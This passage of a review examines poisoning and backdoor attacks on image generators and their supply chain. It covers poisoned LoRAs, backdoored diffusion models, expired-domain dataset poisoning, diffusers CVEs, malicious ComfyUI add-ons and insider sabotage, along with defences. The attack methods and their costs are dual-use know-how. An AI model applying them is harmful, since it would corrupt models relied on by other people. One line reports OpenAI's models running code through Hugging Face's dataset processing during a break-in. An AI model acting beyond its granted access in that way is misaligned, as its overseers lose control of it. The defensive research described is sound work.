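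Reducing the strength weakened the attack much more than changing the model. At half strength, the logo appeared in 32% to 54% of pictures, and the phishing address never appeared for at least four LoRAs. In merges, the outcome depended on the clean LoRA's weight. The poisoned LoRA in the table below always has a weight of 1.

| Weight of the clean LoRA | Phishing address, trigger word only | Phishing address, with both style words | Explicit pictures, key only |
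|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 83% | 99% | 88% |
| 1.00 | 76% | 97% | 80% |
| 1.50 | 29% | 73% | 46% |

The researchers then merged a poisoned LoRA with one clean LoRA after another. They write in the abstract that the attack survives more than five rounds, but their reported results stop at five. In rounds two through five, the logo and the address appeared in every test picture.

That result probably depends on adding the files at close to full strength. Averaging the two files at each merge would have left only 1/32 of the poisoned update after five rounds, and the address had already stopped appearing at half strength. Users who reduce the strength of each file to balance the styles would probably weaken the attack without knowing it.

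### The field test and real users

Chen and colleagues uploaded poisoned LoRAs to Civitai and Liblib and generated pictures with the platforms' online services. Neither platform's checks flagged the files. The researchers tested only the logo and the address there, because explicit or bloody pictures would have broken the platforms' rules. They kept the poisoned uploads private and deleted them afterwards, so no other user could download one.

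The researchers published a clean variant of a popular LoRA, and strangers downloaded it more than 100 times within 24 hours. New copies of popular work can evidently gain users quickly. However, nobody outside the research group downloaded, merged or re-uploaded a poisoned LoRA. The "virus-like propagation" in the abstract is therefore a prediction about user behaviour, based on merges that the researchers made themselves.

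Whether a poisoned LoRA would spread depends on how many people republish it and how many downloads their versions get. Suppose 100 people download the file, 2% of them publish a merged version, and each version gets 100 downloads. The next round has 200 downloads and the one after it has 400, so the poison spreads. If only 0.5% publish a merged version, each round is half the size of the last and the poison dies out. The field test measured neither the share of users who republish nor the downloads that merged versions get.

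It is also unclear how long users would take to notice the poisoning. In blind comparisons of pictures made with the style word alone, people preferred the poisoned copy 40% to 60% of the time, so picture quality didn't reveal it. The Nike logo was easier to notice. In tests with five samplers on the two platforms, when the prompt didn't include "sportswear", the logo still appeared in 8% to 27% of pictures, after subtracting the rate for the clean LoRA. Someone who kept getting unwanted logos might well complain, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that a poisoned file would survive user reports or later scans. Both platforms acknowledged the researchers' warnings but gave no detailed plans for a fix.

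### Generators that supply training pictures

Developers who have too few photographs to train an image classifier can generate additional images by prompting a diffusion model with each class name, which they then use as the label. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens if the diffusion model comes from an attacker.

The attacker trains the generator on pictures in which one class, such as golf balls, always has a faint pattern. The generator learns to draw the pattern as part of a golf ball. A developer who uses it to generate pictures of golf balls gets good pictures with correct labels, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate the pattern with golf balls. The attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of anything else, and the classifier will tend to classify it as a golf ball. Unlike most backdoored generators, this one needs no trigger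 in its prompt or starting noise.

On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch, then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The table compares an attack through the generated pictures with the usual attack, which poisons the classifier's real training pictures directly. The first column lists existing methods for designing the pattern.

| Pattern | Direct, higher dose | Through the generator, whole class marked | Direct, lower dose | Through the generator, half the class marked |
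|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

Simple patterns, such as SIG's faint stripes, passed through the generator almost intact when every image in the class had them. Finer patterns lost strength. The developer would have little reason to be suspicious, because the classifiers were at least 94.1% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 93.8% for one trained only on clean real data.

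Pan and colleagues had found that training on a generator's pictures could almost eliminate a patch attack. The results probably differ because their patched pictures were rare and had false labels, whereas here the labels are true and every picture of the class carries the pattern. A generator that faithfully reproduces this training data also reproduces the poison.

Few people train a high-resolution generator from scratch, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten ImageNet classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on pictures with the COMBAT pattern gave a success rate of only 2.5%. The autoencoder discards fine detail, and the denoising network tends to remove faint patterns as if they were noise. Redesigning the pattern to survive blurring and changing the training loss raised the rate to 46.5%. The rate for SIG was 63.7%.

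The improvement required control of the training run, so an outsider who can only add pictures to someone else's fine-tuning set would find the attack harder, at least with a fine pattern. The fine-tuning tests also used stronger patterns on the pictures shown to the finished classifier than on the training pictures. For COMBAT, the limit rose from 10 to 25 steps out of 255 per pixel. The attacks might succeed less often at the original strength.

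Developers who depend most on generated data are also vulnerable to the attack. In one test, a classifier that used CLIP's image features learned CIFAR-10 classes from generated images alone, and the attack succeeded up to 64.5% of the time.

### Traffic signs

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) starts from the familiar objection that an attacker can rarely put a trigger in someone else's starting noise. The researchers train the generator with a small noise pattern present for only part of the denoising process, such as steps 750 to 250. The model learns to draw a picture with the attacker's mark when the pattern is present and the user has asked for one chosen class, and to ignore the pattern for other classes.

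Ordinary random noise then sometimes sets off the behaviour. In tests on German traffic signs, it did so in about 15% of pictures of the chosen class when the pattern was 4 pixels wide and about 1% when it was 8 pixels wide, probably because random noise resembles a small pattern more often. In the main tests, between 3% and 29% of generated pictures of the chosen class contained the mark, and pictures of other classes almost never did.

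The researchers generated training sets for CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs) and CALISA, their own collection of 40 classes of Canadian and US signs. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on pictures with the mark, a magenta square 8 pixels wide. In the same-class attack, the generator draws the requested object with the square, so the label is correct. In the one-to-one attack, it draws an object from one other class with the square, and in the all-to-one attack, it draws an object from any class with the square, so both attacks produce false labels. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original DDPM sampler and the second is for the faster DDIM sampler.

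| Attack | CIFAR-10 | German signs | Canadian and US signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-class, correct labels | 96% / 49% | 28% / 18% | 64% / 29% |
| One-to-one, false labels | 91% / 70% | 80% / 99% | 100% / 54% |
| All-to-one, false labels | 95% / 69% | 99% / 79% | 87% / 97% |
| No attack | 12% / 11% | 4% / 3% | 2% / 1% |

The pictures look correct only in the same-class attack, which was much weaker on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that signs are easy to recognise. Clean classifiers were about 98% accurate on signs and about 85% accurate on CIFAR-10, so a magenta square was less useful for classifying signs.

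False labels worked with very few marked pictures. In the one-to-one attack on the Canadian and US signs, 2.7% of the chosen class had the mark under the DDPM sampler, which would be about 27 of the 1,000 training pictures, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. As with other unusual triggers, no clean example contradicted the false association. With DDIM, 3.9% of the class had the mark but the success rate was only 54%, so the amount of poison isn't the only factor.

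Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably accept the classifier. Looking at the pictures would reveal more. Aiken and colleagues chose a bright square because software can count it easily. They write that a real attacker could use something subtler, but they didn't test this. The experiments also used datasets of cropped pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether a sticker on a real sign would fool a car.

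### Diffusion models that clean pictures for other systems

Some defences use a diffusion model to protect a classifier. In adversarial purification, a program adds a little noise to a picture and then denoises it, which tends to remove pixel changes designed to fool the classifier. Two years before the LoRA and traffic-sign experiments, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* that a tampered diffusion model could defeat this protection.

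Their attack, DIFF2, first computes one pattern r that makes a substitute classifier misread almost any picture. It then blends the pattern into each picture x:

x_r = (1−α)·x + α·r

With α at 0.06, a pixel value of 0.6 and a pattern value of −1 give 0.564 − 0.06 = 0.504, a barely visible change. The attacker then trains the diffusion model with the ordinary noise-prediction loss on clean pictures and pictures with the pattern. The model learns to treat the pattern as part of a normal picture, so it restores the pattern instead of removing it.

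On CIFAR-10, purification with a clean diffusion model left 11.6% of the patterned pictures misclassified, compared with 81.7% for the tampered model. The tampered model still removed other attackers' pixel changes almost as well as the clean one. Accuracy on pictures altered by a standard attack was 84.5% with the tampered model and 86.3% with the clean one, so a routine test of the defence would not reveal the problem.

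Li and colleagues also tried an attacker who can only add pictures to the victim's fine-tuning data.

| Share of fine-tuning data with the pattern | Patterned pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 1% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 79.1% |

If the victim fine-tunes on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 0.3% is 150 images. The 41.5% includes errors that would occur anyway, so the poison adds about 30 percentage points. Any wrong label counts as a success, and causing one is easier than forcing a particular label. Still, this is a strong result for so little data. The model also trains without captions, so a filter that compares captions with images could not be used.

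The attack's success depends on how closely the victim's classifier resembles the substitute. Against a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, the fully tampered model caused errors in only 35.4% of patterned pictures. Adding a transformer to the substitutes raised this to 57.3%. Training the victim's classifier to resist pixel changes cut the error rate to 22–28%, but an attacker who prepared for that defence and used a stronger pattern raised it again to 50–62%.

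## Measurements of how exposed web datasets are

Many poisoning experiments start with altered images already in the training data, but an outsider must first get them there. Public web datasets make this easier because their publishers usually distribute image URLs rather than the images themselves.

### Datasets made of links

LAION built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of public web pages. It used CLIP to filter out images with mismatched captions, which removed about 90% of the data. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), 5.85 billion image-caption pairs remained, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and redistributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems.

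Most users download the images from the original websites with a free program called img2dataset. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that one computer can download 100 million images in 20 hours, and ten can download all five billion in a week. DataComp CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, is also an index of links and text (*DataComp*, 2023).

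Pictures can disappear or change between collection and download. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tested were dead. *Theia* (2026) reports that dead links also hampered its download of Incidents1M, another dataset of links, and that it had to guard against saving error pages as images.

A changed picture is a security problem, whereas a dead link only makes the dataset smaller. The caption and CLIP score both belong to the old picture, so the new one has not been compared with its caption unless the developer repeats the CLIP check after downloading.

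### Expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how much of the material in web datasets a stranger could take over. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and serve any file at the addresses the dataset lists. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and a later user receive different images from the same link. The attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download the data, but cannot change the captions.

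In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, running the lookups from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains held by speculators, which are often slow and expensive to buy. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

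The table shows six of the datasets. The figures in the last three columns are minimums, and the image counts follow from the percentages.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
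| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones can be exposed too. On the day COYO-700M was released, while the study was under way, an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its developers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

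### What $60 buys

The study is best known for its estimate that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. The estimate is sound for those two datasets, but people often quote it without its conditions. It is based on July 2023 prices for holding the domains for one year, so it applies only to victims who download the data while the attacker holds them. The researchers also extend the estimate to every dataset in the study, which is less certain. In the caption of their cost chart, they claim only that $60 is "often" enough, and for LAION-2B-en they guarantee only 0.01% even for $1,000.

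The researchers bought some domains but poisoned nothing, and their server returned an error message for every image request. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, a talk about the work, Carlini said that the purchased domains gave the team control of 0.01% of each dataset.

For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,800 images. About 100 were enough to corrupt a concept in the Nightshade experiments, but an attacker who buys the cheapest domains has to accept whatever captions come with them. If 0.1% of those captions mention dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, the attacker gets about 41 pictures of dogs, while the 2% ratio from Nightshade's small model would require about 8,200. The attacker would do better to choose domains by their captions as well as their price, since a domain that once belonged to a dog breeder would supply many more pictures of dogs.

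Carlini and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M. They looked for suitable captions on domains that together cost no more than $1,000, then replaced 1,000 of the pictures in their own copy of the dataset. They made a CLIP-type model misclassify a chosen picture. They also tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The experiment shows that an attacker does not need to control the captions, at least against a CLIP-type model.

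### Who was still downloading

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. The researchers bought six domains for each of the ten datasets and recorded requests to them for a year from August 2022. They received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. They therefore counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images listed on their domains and if those images made up at least half of its requests.

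By this strict standard, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, since the method doesn't count anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses. Few people downloaded the billion-image datasets in full, because most users take a smaller subset such as LAION-Aesthetics. The logs don't identify the downloaders or what they trained. A company that still had its own copy from an earlier year was not at risk.

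A second attack in the same study targets datasets built from scheduled snapshots. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. The snapshot then keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later. The researchers estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, but this figure doesn't account for limits such as bans on repeat offenders. The attack matters mainly for language models, although some image datasets also include pictures from Wikipedia.

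### Hash checks and their cost

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues propose that the publisher list a cryptographic hash of each original image next to its link. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one pixel gives a different string. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash differs from the listed one.

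Pictures with harmless edits also fail the check. The researchers had kept the original pictures of CC-3M from 2018 and compared them with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. The check would have discarded 62% of the available pictures, most of them presumably because websites had resized or recompressed them. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, stay the same after small edits and would keep more pictures. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

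After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images: CC-3M, CC-12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. A note to the paper's table of datasets contradicts this for LAION-5B, describing its hashes as covering only the text of links and captions. However, when LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version of the dataset, it confirmed that it had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 because of this research.

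Users still have to run the check. The researchers added it as an option to img2dataset, which accounts for about three-quarters of the requests they recorded, so in principle one change could protect most users. However, although the older face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

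Even a perfect hash check shows only that an image has not changed since the publisher first collected it. If an artist or attacker had already altered the image by then, the hash still matches and the poisoned image stays in the dataset.

### Illegal and harmful material in LAION-5B

Audits of LAION-5B for other kinds of unwanted material give some idea of how closely anyone had inspected the data. The most serious finding was child sexual abuse material, which Thiel (2023) searched for at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly by comparing images with hashes of known illegal pictures (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008 (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*). The researchers had examined about 32 million entries and considered the number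 "a significant undercount" (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023).

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after it had been public for more than a year, but this could not remove the copies other people had made. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that a dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the data.

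In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organisations had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known illegal images and links, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links. LAION had already computed image hashes to guard against poisoning, so it could find the matches without opening any images. It also removed about 65 million entries with a high score for sexual content and suspicious text. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit, but that applies only to material its partners already knew about, since a list of hashes cannot identify new images.

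These links made up about 0.00004% of the dataset. They remained even though LAION had built filters to remove such material before release, and LAION later concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough. Deliberate poison is likely to be harder to find, because it looks harmless and no organisation keeps a comparable list of poisoned pictures.

Other audits found less extreme problems on a much larger scale. Birhane and Prabhu (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, used software to rate captions and found nearly 12% more hateful content in LAION-2B-en than in the smaller LAION-400M. A related audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), used samples of 12.8 million and 3.2 million captions. Birhane and Prabhu also found that an image-only filter left harmful captions in place. LAION-5B also contains an estimated 700 million duplicate images.

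In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. CommonPool's developers had used face-detection software so that the download program could blur faces, but the software missed at least 100 million faces. Users have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets more than two million times.

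### Whether curation has improved

Wu (2025), in *Emerging Data-Centric Risks Across the AI Lifecycle*, a dissertation at Saarland University, studied the effects of dataset curation by examining the images that models generate. Wu gave three versions of Stable Diffusion the same 1,334 prompts, chosen because they tend to produce unsafe pictures, and an automatic checker judged ten pictures per prompt. To measure gender bias, Wu requested 50 portraits for each of ten occupations and calculated how far the split between men and women was from even, where 0 means an equal split and 0.5 means that everyone shown has the same gender.

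| Model | Developer's stated filtering | Unsafe pictures | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None for sexual content | 20.9% | 0.417 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Filter for sexual content | 14.4% | 0.456 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 11.3% | 0.490 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in sexual content. When Wu and a second reviewer examined pictures from prompts about violence, hate, politics and disturbing scenes, they found similar levels of unsafe content in all three versions. The gender imbalance became worse. The share of pictures of cooks that showed men rose from 55% in the first model to 100% in SDXL.

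This evidence about the data is indirect, because the three models also differ in their text encoders and image networks, and Stability AI did not disclose how it filtered SDXL's training set. Still, the results suggest that developers improve what they specifically look for, which gives little reassurance about poisoned images.

### Looking for deliberate poison

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out their attack. They looked for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. They found one in CC-3M, owned by a speculator who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. In LAION-400M, between 175 and 183 million pictures had changed within nine months, though the similarity measure was strict enough that ordinary edits could count as changes. They inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the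 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This is reasonable evidence that nobody had attacked those two datasets on a large scale through expired domains by 2022. It can't reveal much about artists who poison their own work, because their websites don't change hands. It also predates the public release of Nightshade in January 2024.

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, according to its developers. The download count doesn't measure how many poisoned pictures went online or how many of them a crawler collected. If every download led to 20 poisoned pictures, and all of them entered a dataset the size of Re-LAION-5B, those 5 million pictures would make up 0.09% of the data. They would be spread over thousands of subjects, so rare names would again be more at risk than common words.

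The best-known public datasets are also too old to contain many of these pictures. LAION-5B and Re-LAION-5B use web pages collected up to September 2022, and CommonPool uses pages from 2014 to 2022. A Nightshade picture can enter them only if a website owner puts it at an address the dataset already lists, and a hash check would reject it. Developers who crawl the web themselves or buy recent collections are more exposed.

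Interest in poisoning has spread beyond artists. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that aims to feed misleading or corrupted material to future models to make them less useful. Neither this movement nor Nightshade's popularity is evidence that a real training set contains poison or that a released model has been harmed. The LAION and CommonPool audits don't show whether those datasets are poisoned, because they looked for illegal, hateful or private material and not for hidden pixel changes. A lack of reports from developers would also be weak evidence that poisoning hasn't happened, because companies often keep their training data secret, as Hong and colleagues point out, and have little to gain by announcing that someone has poisoned it.

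Researchers could run a detector such as LightShed on a sample of recent web pictures to measure how many are poisoned, but they would need to account for false alarms. If one picture in 10,000 is poisoned and the detector wrongly flags one clean picture in 1,000, a sample of a million would contain about 100 poisoned pictures and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Running the same detector on pictures archived before 2024 would show how many alarms to expect without any Nightshade images.

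## Reported incidents and software flaws

An attacker who can run code on a developer's computer can steal passwords or change the training data and weights directly, without needing to poison images. Most of the best-documented security problems around image generators since 2024 involve either this kind of code execution or insiders who already had access. They include both real attacks and flaws that researchers reported, with no known victims.

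### A misplaced check in the diffusers library

Hugging Face's diffusers is the standard software library for loading and running diffusion models. In *FaceHugger*, a report for the company Zafran Security, Zaban and Shani (2026) say it is downloaded about 7 million times a month, though many of those downloads probably come from automated systems that reinstall it for each job. They found that a malicious model repository (an online folder that holds a model's files) could run code on any computer that loaded it.

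Most repositories contain only weights and settings, and diffusers supplies the code. Some models need extra code written by the repository's author. This code could do anything on the user's computer, so diffusers is supposed to run it only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option.

The library checked files for custom code when it downloaded them, but not when it later loaded them from disk and ran whatever code they contained. It could therefore run code that the download check had not examined or recognised. This could happen in several ways, which now have separate entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

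| Entry | Severity out of 10 | Why the check missed the code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The two stages used different rules to recognise custom code |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The repository could change between the check and the rest of the download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | Some ways of loading a model skipped the check or applied it to the wrong repository |

Zaban and Shani credit another researcher with the last entry, which covers three variants. OSV's public vulnerability record *CVE-2026-44513* gives the same root cause.

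CVE-2026-45804 has a lower score because it depends on timing. In Zafran's tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository, and the victim had to be downloading the model for the first time. If 10,000 people a day did this with a popular model, a single change would have, on average, about a 3% chance of catching anyone. An attacker would have to make the change and undo it many times.

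Version 0.38.0 of diffusers moved the check to the point where the library loads code, so it applies however the code arrives. Hugging Face released this version on May 1, 2026, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), or on April 30, according to Zafran's timeline. Zafran had reported two of the flaws in March and published its explanation on July 27, so users had almost three months to update before the details became widely known.

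Zafran dates the public entry for CVE-2026-45804 to May 20, but the official record, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), dates from July 15. Companies that rely on such records to decide what to update may not have learned of the flaw until more than ten weeks after the fix. The record includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists a working demonstration but no known attack. A statistical forecast from October estimated a 0.37% chance of an attack in the following 30 days.

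Zaban and Shani reported a related flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. The code could change after the user had agreed to run it. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models ran code through the company's dataset processing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

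### Malicious add-ons for ComfyUI

ComfyUI is a popular graphical program for running Stable Diffusion, and users extend it with add-ons known as custom nodes. In June 2024, an add-on called ComfyUI_LLMVISION, which connected ComfyUI to language models such as GPT-4, turned out to be malicious, though ComfyUI's own code was not at fault. A code review for vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) confirmed that the add-on stole private information, including browser passwords.

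The hackers said they believed that AI art harms the creative industry, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users with Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*. This stated motive could be cover for ordinary theft. If they meant it, they shared a grievance with many Nightshade users, but their method required no knowledge of how models learn.

Malicious add-ons later reached ComfyUI's official registry too. Comfy Org's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* describes two packs that an attacker uploaded between October 17 and 19. The report's timeline gives the year as 2025, although its summary gives 2024. An automated scanner flagged suspicious code on October 21, and the registry's staff reviewed and banned the packs, which had been downloaded 790 times by then. That count doesn't measure how many people lost data, since one person may download a pack several times or never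 run it.

Comfy Org had begun planning its scanner after the LLMVISION case. Its *ComfyUI 2025 Jan Security Update* (2025) also announced that it would block verified add-ons with obfuscated code and eventually stop published add-ons from installing further software themselves. Both rules make it easier for a reviewer to see everything an add-on does.

Add-ons written without malicious intent can also be dangerous. Onitza-Klugman, McNamara and Ward (2024) examined the ComfyUI ecosystem, which had over 1,300 add-ons, in *Don't Get Too Comfortable* and showed that seemingly minor mistakes in some of them could let an attacker take over the whole server. These were demonstrations by security researchers, not attacks on users.

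### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Anonymous posts made the story public in October, and the people involved have since given very different accounts of how extensive the interference was.

| Account | When it happened | What the intern disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous posts | Not stated consistently | Training on more than 8,000 H100 chips, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars |
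| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | A research project of one team, but no commercial projects or large language models |
| The intern, Tian Keyu | About ten days | Another intern's programs, about five times |
| Former colleagues | March to July 2024 | An image generator, then a video generator and the cluster that trained it |

ByteDance called the figures in the posts exaggerated, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* notes that the company did not give its own estimate of the loss, and treats a further claim, that the intern had used malware from Hugging Face, as rumour.

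ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Bloomberg later saw a ruling that ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). The court rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

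Tian admits he interfered and that this was wrong. In a podcast that month, he said another intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs, and that he had used a script in response to stall or stop that intern's work. He denied touching anyone else's experiments. Within hours, former colleagues published a long statement contradicting him.

The colleagues' version is the most relevant to image generators. According to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), they allege that Tian mixed random noise into the weights of a text encoder, rescaled the weights so that their overall size looked normal, and supplied the encoder for LlamaGen, an autoregressive image generator. They say the generator trained badly until a colleague downloaded the original encoder again, and that nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

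They say he then targeted Goku, a diffusion-based video project, by changing the cluster's copy of PyTorch, the software that ran the training. One change doubled the adjustments to the model's weights at a step meant to limit them, while the logs showed normal values. Another made a process stop communicating with the rest, with a probability between 1 in 262,144 and 1 in 2,097,152.

Such rare faults can still ruin a large run. If each process communicates once a second and fails at the higher of those probabilities, one process alone would fail about every three days, but a run with 100 processes would fail about every 44 minutes. An engineer who tested a single machine would probably see nothing wrong and might blame the hardware. The colleagues say Goku's training broke down every day or two at first and every two or three hours later, and that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked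 shifts around the clock to find the cause. On July 30, one of them noticed altered code on a machine. Its login records listed only the machine's owner and Tian.

Phoenix checked the GitHub profiles of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The statement therefore probably comes from people with direct knowledge, but this doesn't confirm each allegation. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when Phoenix published. All sides accept the narrower claim that an insider deliberately disrupted colleagues' training. None of these accounts describes poisoned images or a backdoor in a model, although Chinese media often call the case "poisoning". The colleagues do allege a backdoor in the computer system, left on a shared disk, that could run text from a chosen folder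 as commands.

In September 2024, another insider in Beijing, an engineer surnamed Wang, used an old password to log in to a company cluster that his department no longer had permission to use. He started a command to delete another department's folder and went home. It ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it. The folder held models that generate 3D objects from text, along with their training data, and the deletion affected about 89 terabytes, according to *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home). A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), citing China's top prosecutors, calls it Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

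### Safeguards for files and downloads

Older PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, a Python format whose files can contain code that runs when they are opened. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. This safeguard has the best evidence behind it, because it keeps code out of the weight file instead of trying to recognise bad files. The security firm Trail of Bits also reviewed safetensors in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. But the format protects only the weight file, and in the diffusers flaws the malicious code was in a separate file beside the weights. Safetensors also does not stop a poisoned LoRA, which contains only numbers.

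A signature lets users detect changes made to a model file after release. The developer signs a hash of the file with a private key, and users can then confirm that the file came from the holder of that key and is unchanged. As with dataset hashes, this helps only users who run the check. If the ByteDance colleagues are right about the noisy text encoder, comparing its hash with that of the public original would have exposed the problem immediately. A signature can't show whether the signer is honest, since the publisher of a backdoored model can sign it too. None of the incidents here is an example of a signature stopping an attack.

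Pinning means requesting one exact version of a repository instead of the latest. It would have prevented the timing attack on diffusers, because the check and the download would have used the same version. It would not have stopped attacks using CVE-2026-44827, because the pinned version could already contain the malicious code. Pinning the diffusers library itself can leave a company exposed if it never updates, because versions before 0.38.0 still have the flaws. A sensible policy is to pin models after reviewing them but keep the loading software current.

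Users can also open unfamiliar models and add-ons on an isolated machine with no saved passwords and little or no network access. The malicious code in the LLMVISION case would have found no browser passwords to steal on such a machine. Jeremy Powell of the software company Sumo Logic, quoted by Mascellino, recommends limiting outgoing connections, separating networks and managing credentials carefully. His reasoning is sound, but this is expert opinion rather than a measured result. Isolation does not remove a backdoor in the weights, which remains when the user moves the model to a working system.

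### Safeguards against insiders, and official advice

An industry source told Yicai that ByteDance had failed to separate its employees' permissions properly. Wang's case is clearer evidence of the need for access controls. His employer had told the whole department to stop using the old cluster, and everyone had acknowledged the message, but Wang's password still worked. Cancelling it would have prevented the deletion.

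People whose job is to change the training code are harder to restrict. A company can require a second person to approve changes to shared software and keep login records where ordinary staff cannot edit them. By the colleagues' account, login records narrowed the search to one person within a day of the discovery, but they had not prevented months of disruption because nobody had a reason to check them. Regularly comparing the installed PyTorch files with a trusted copy would probably have revealed the changes sooner.

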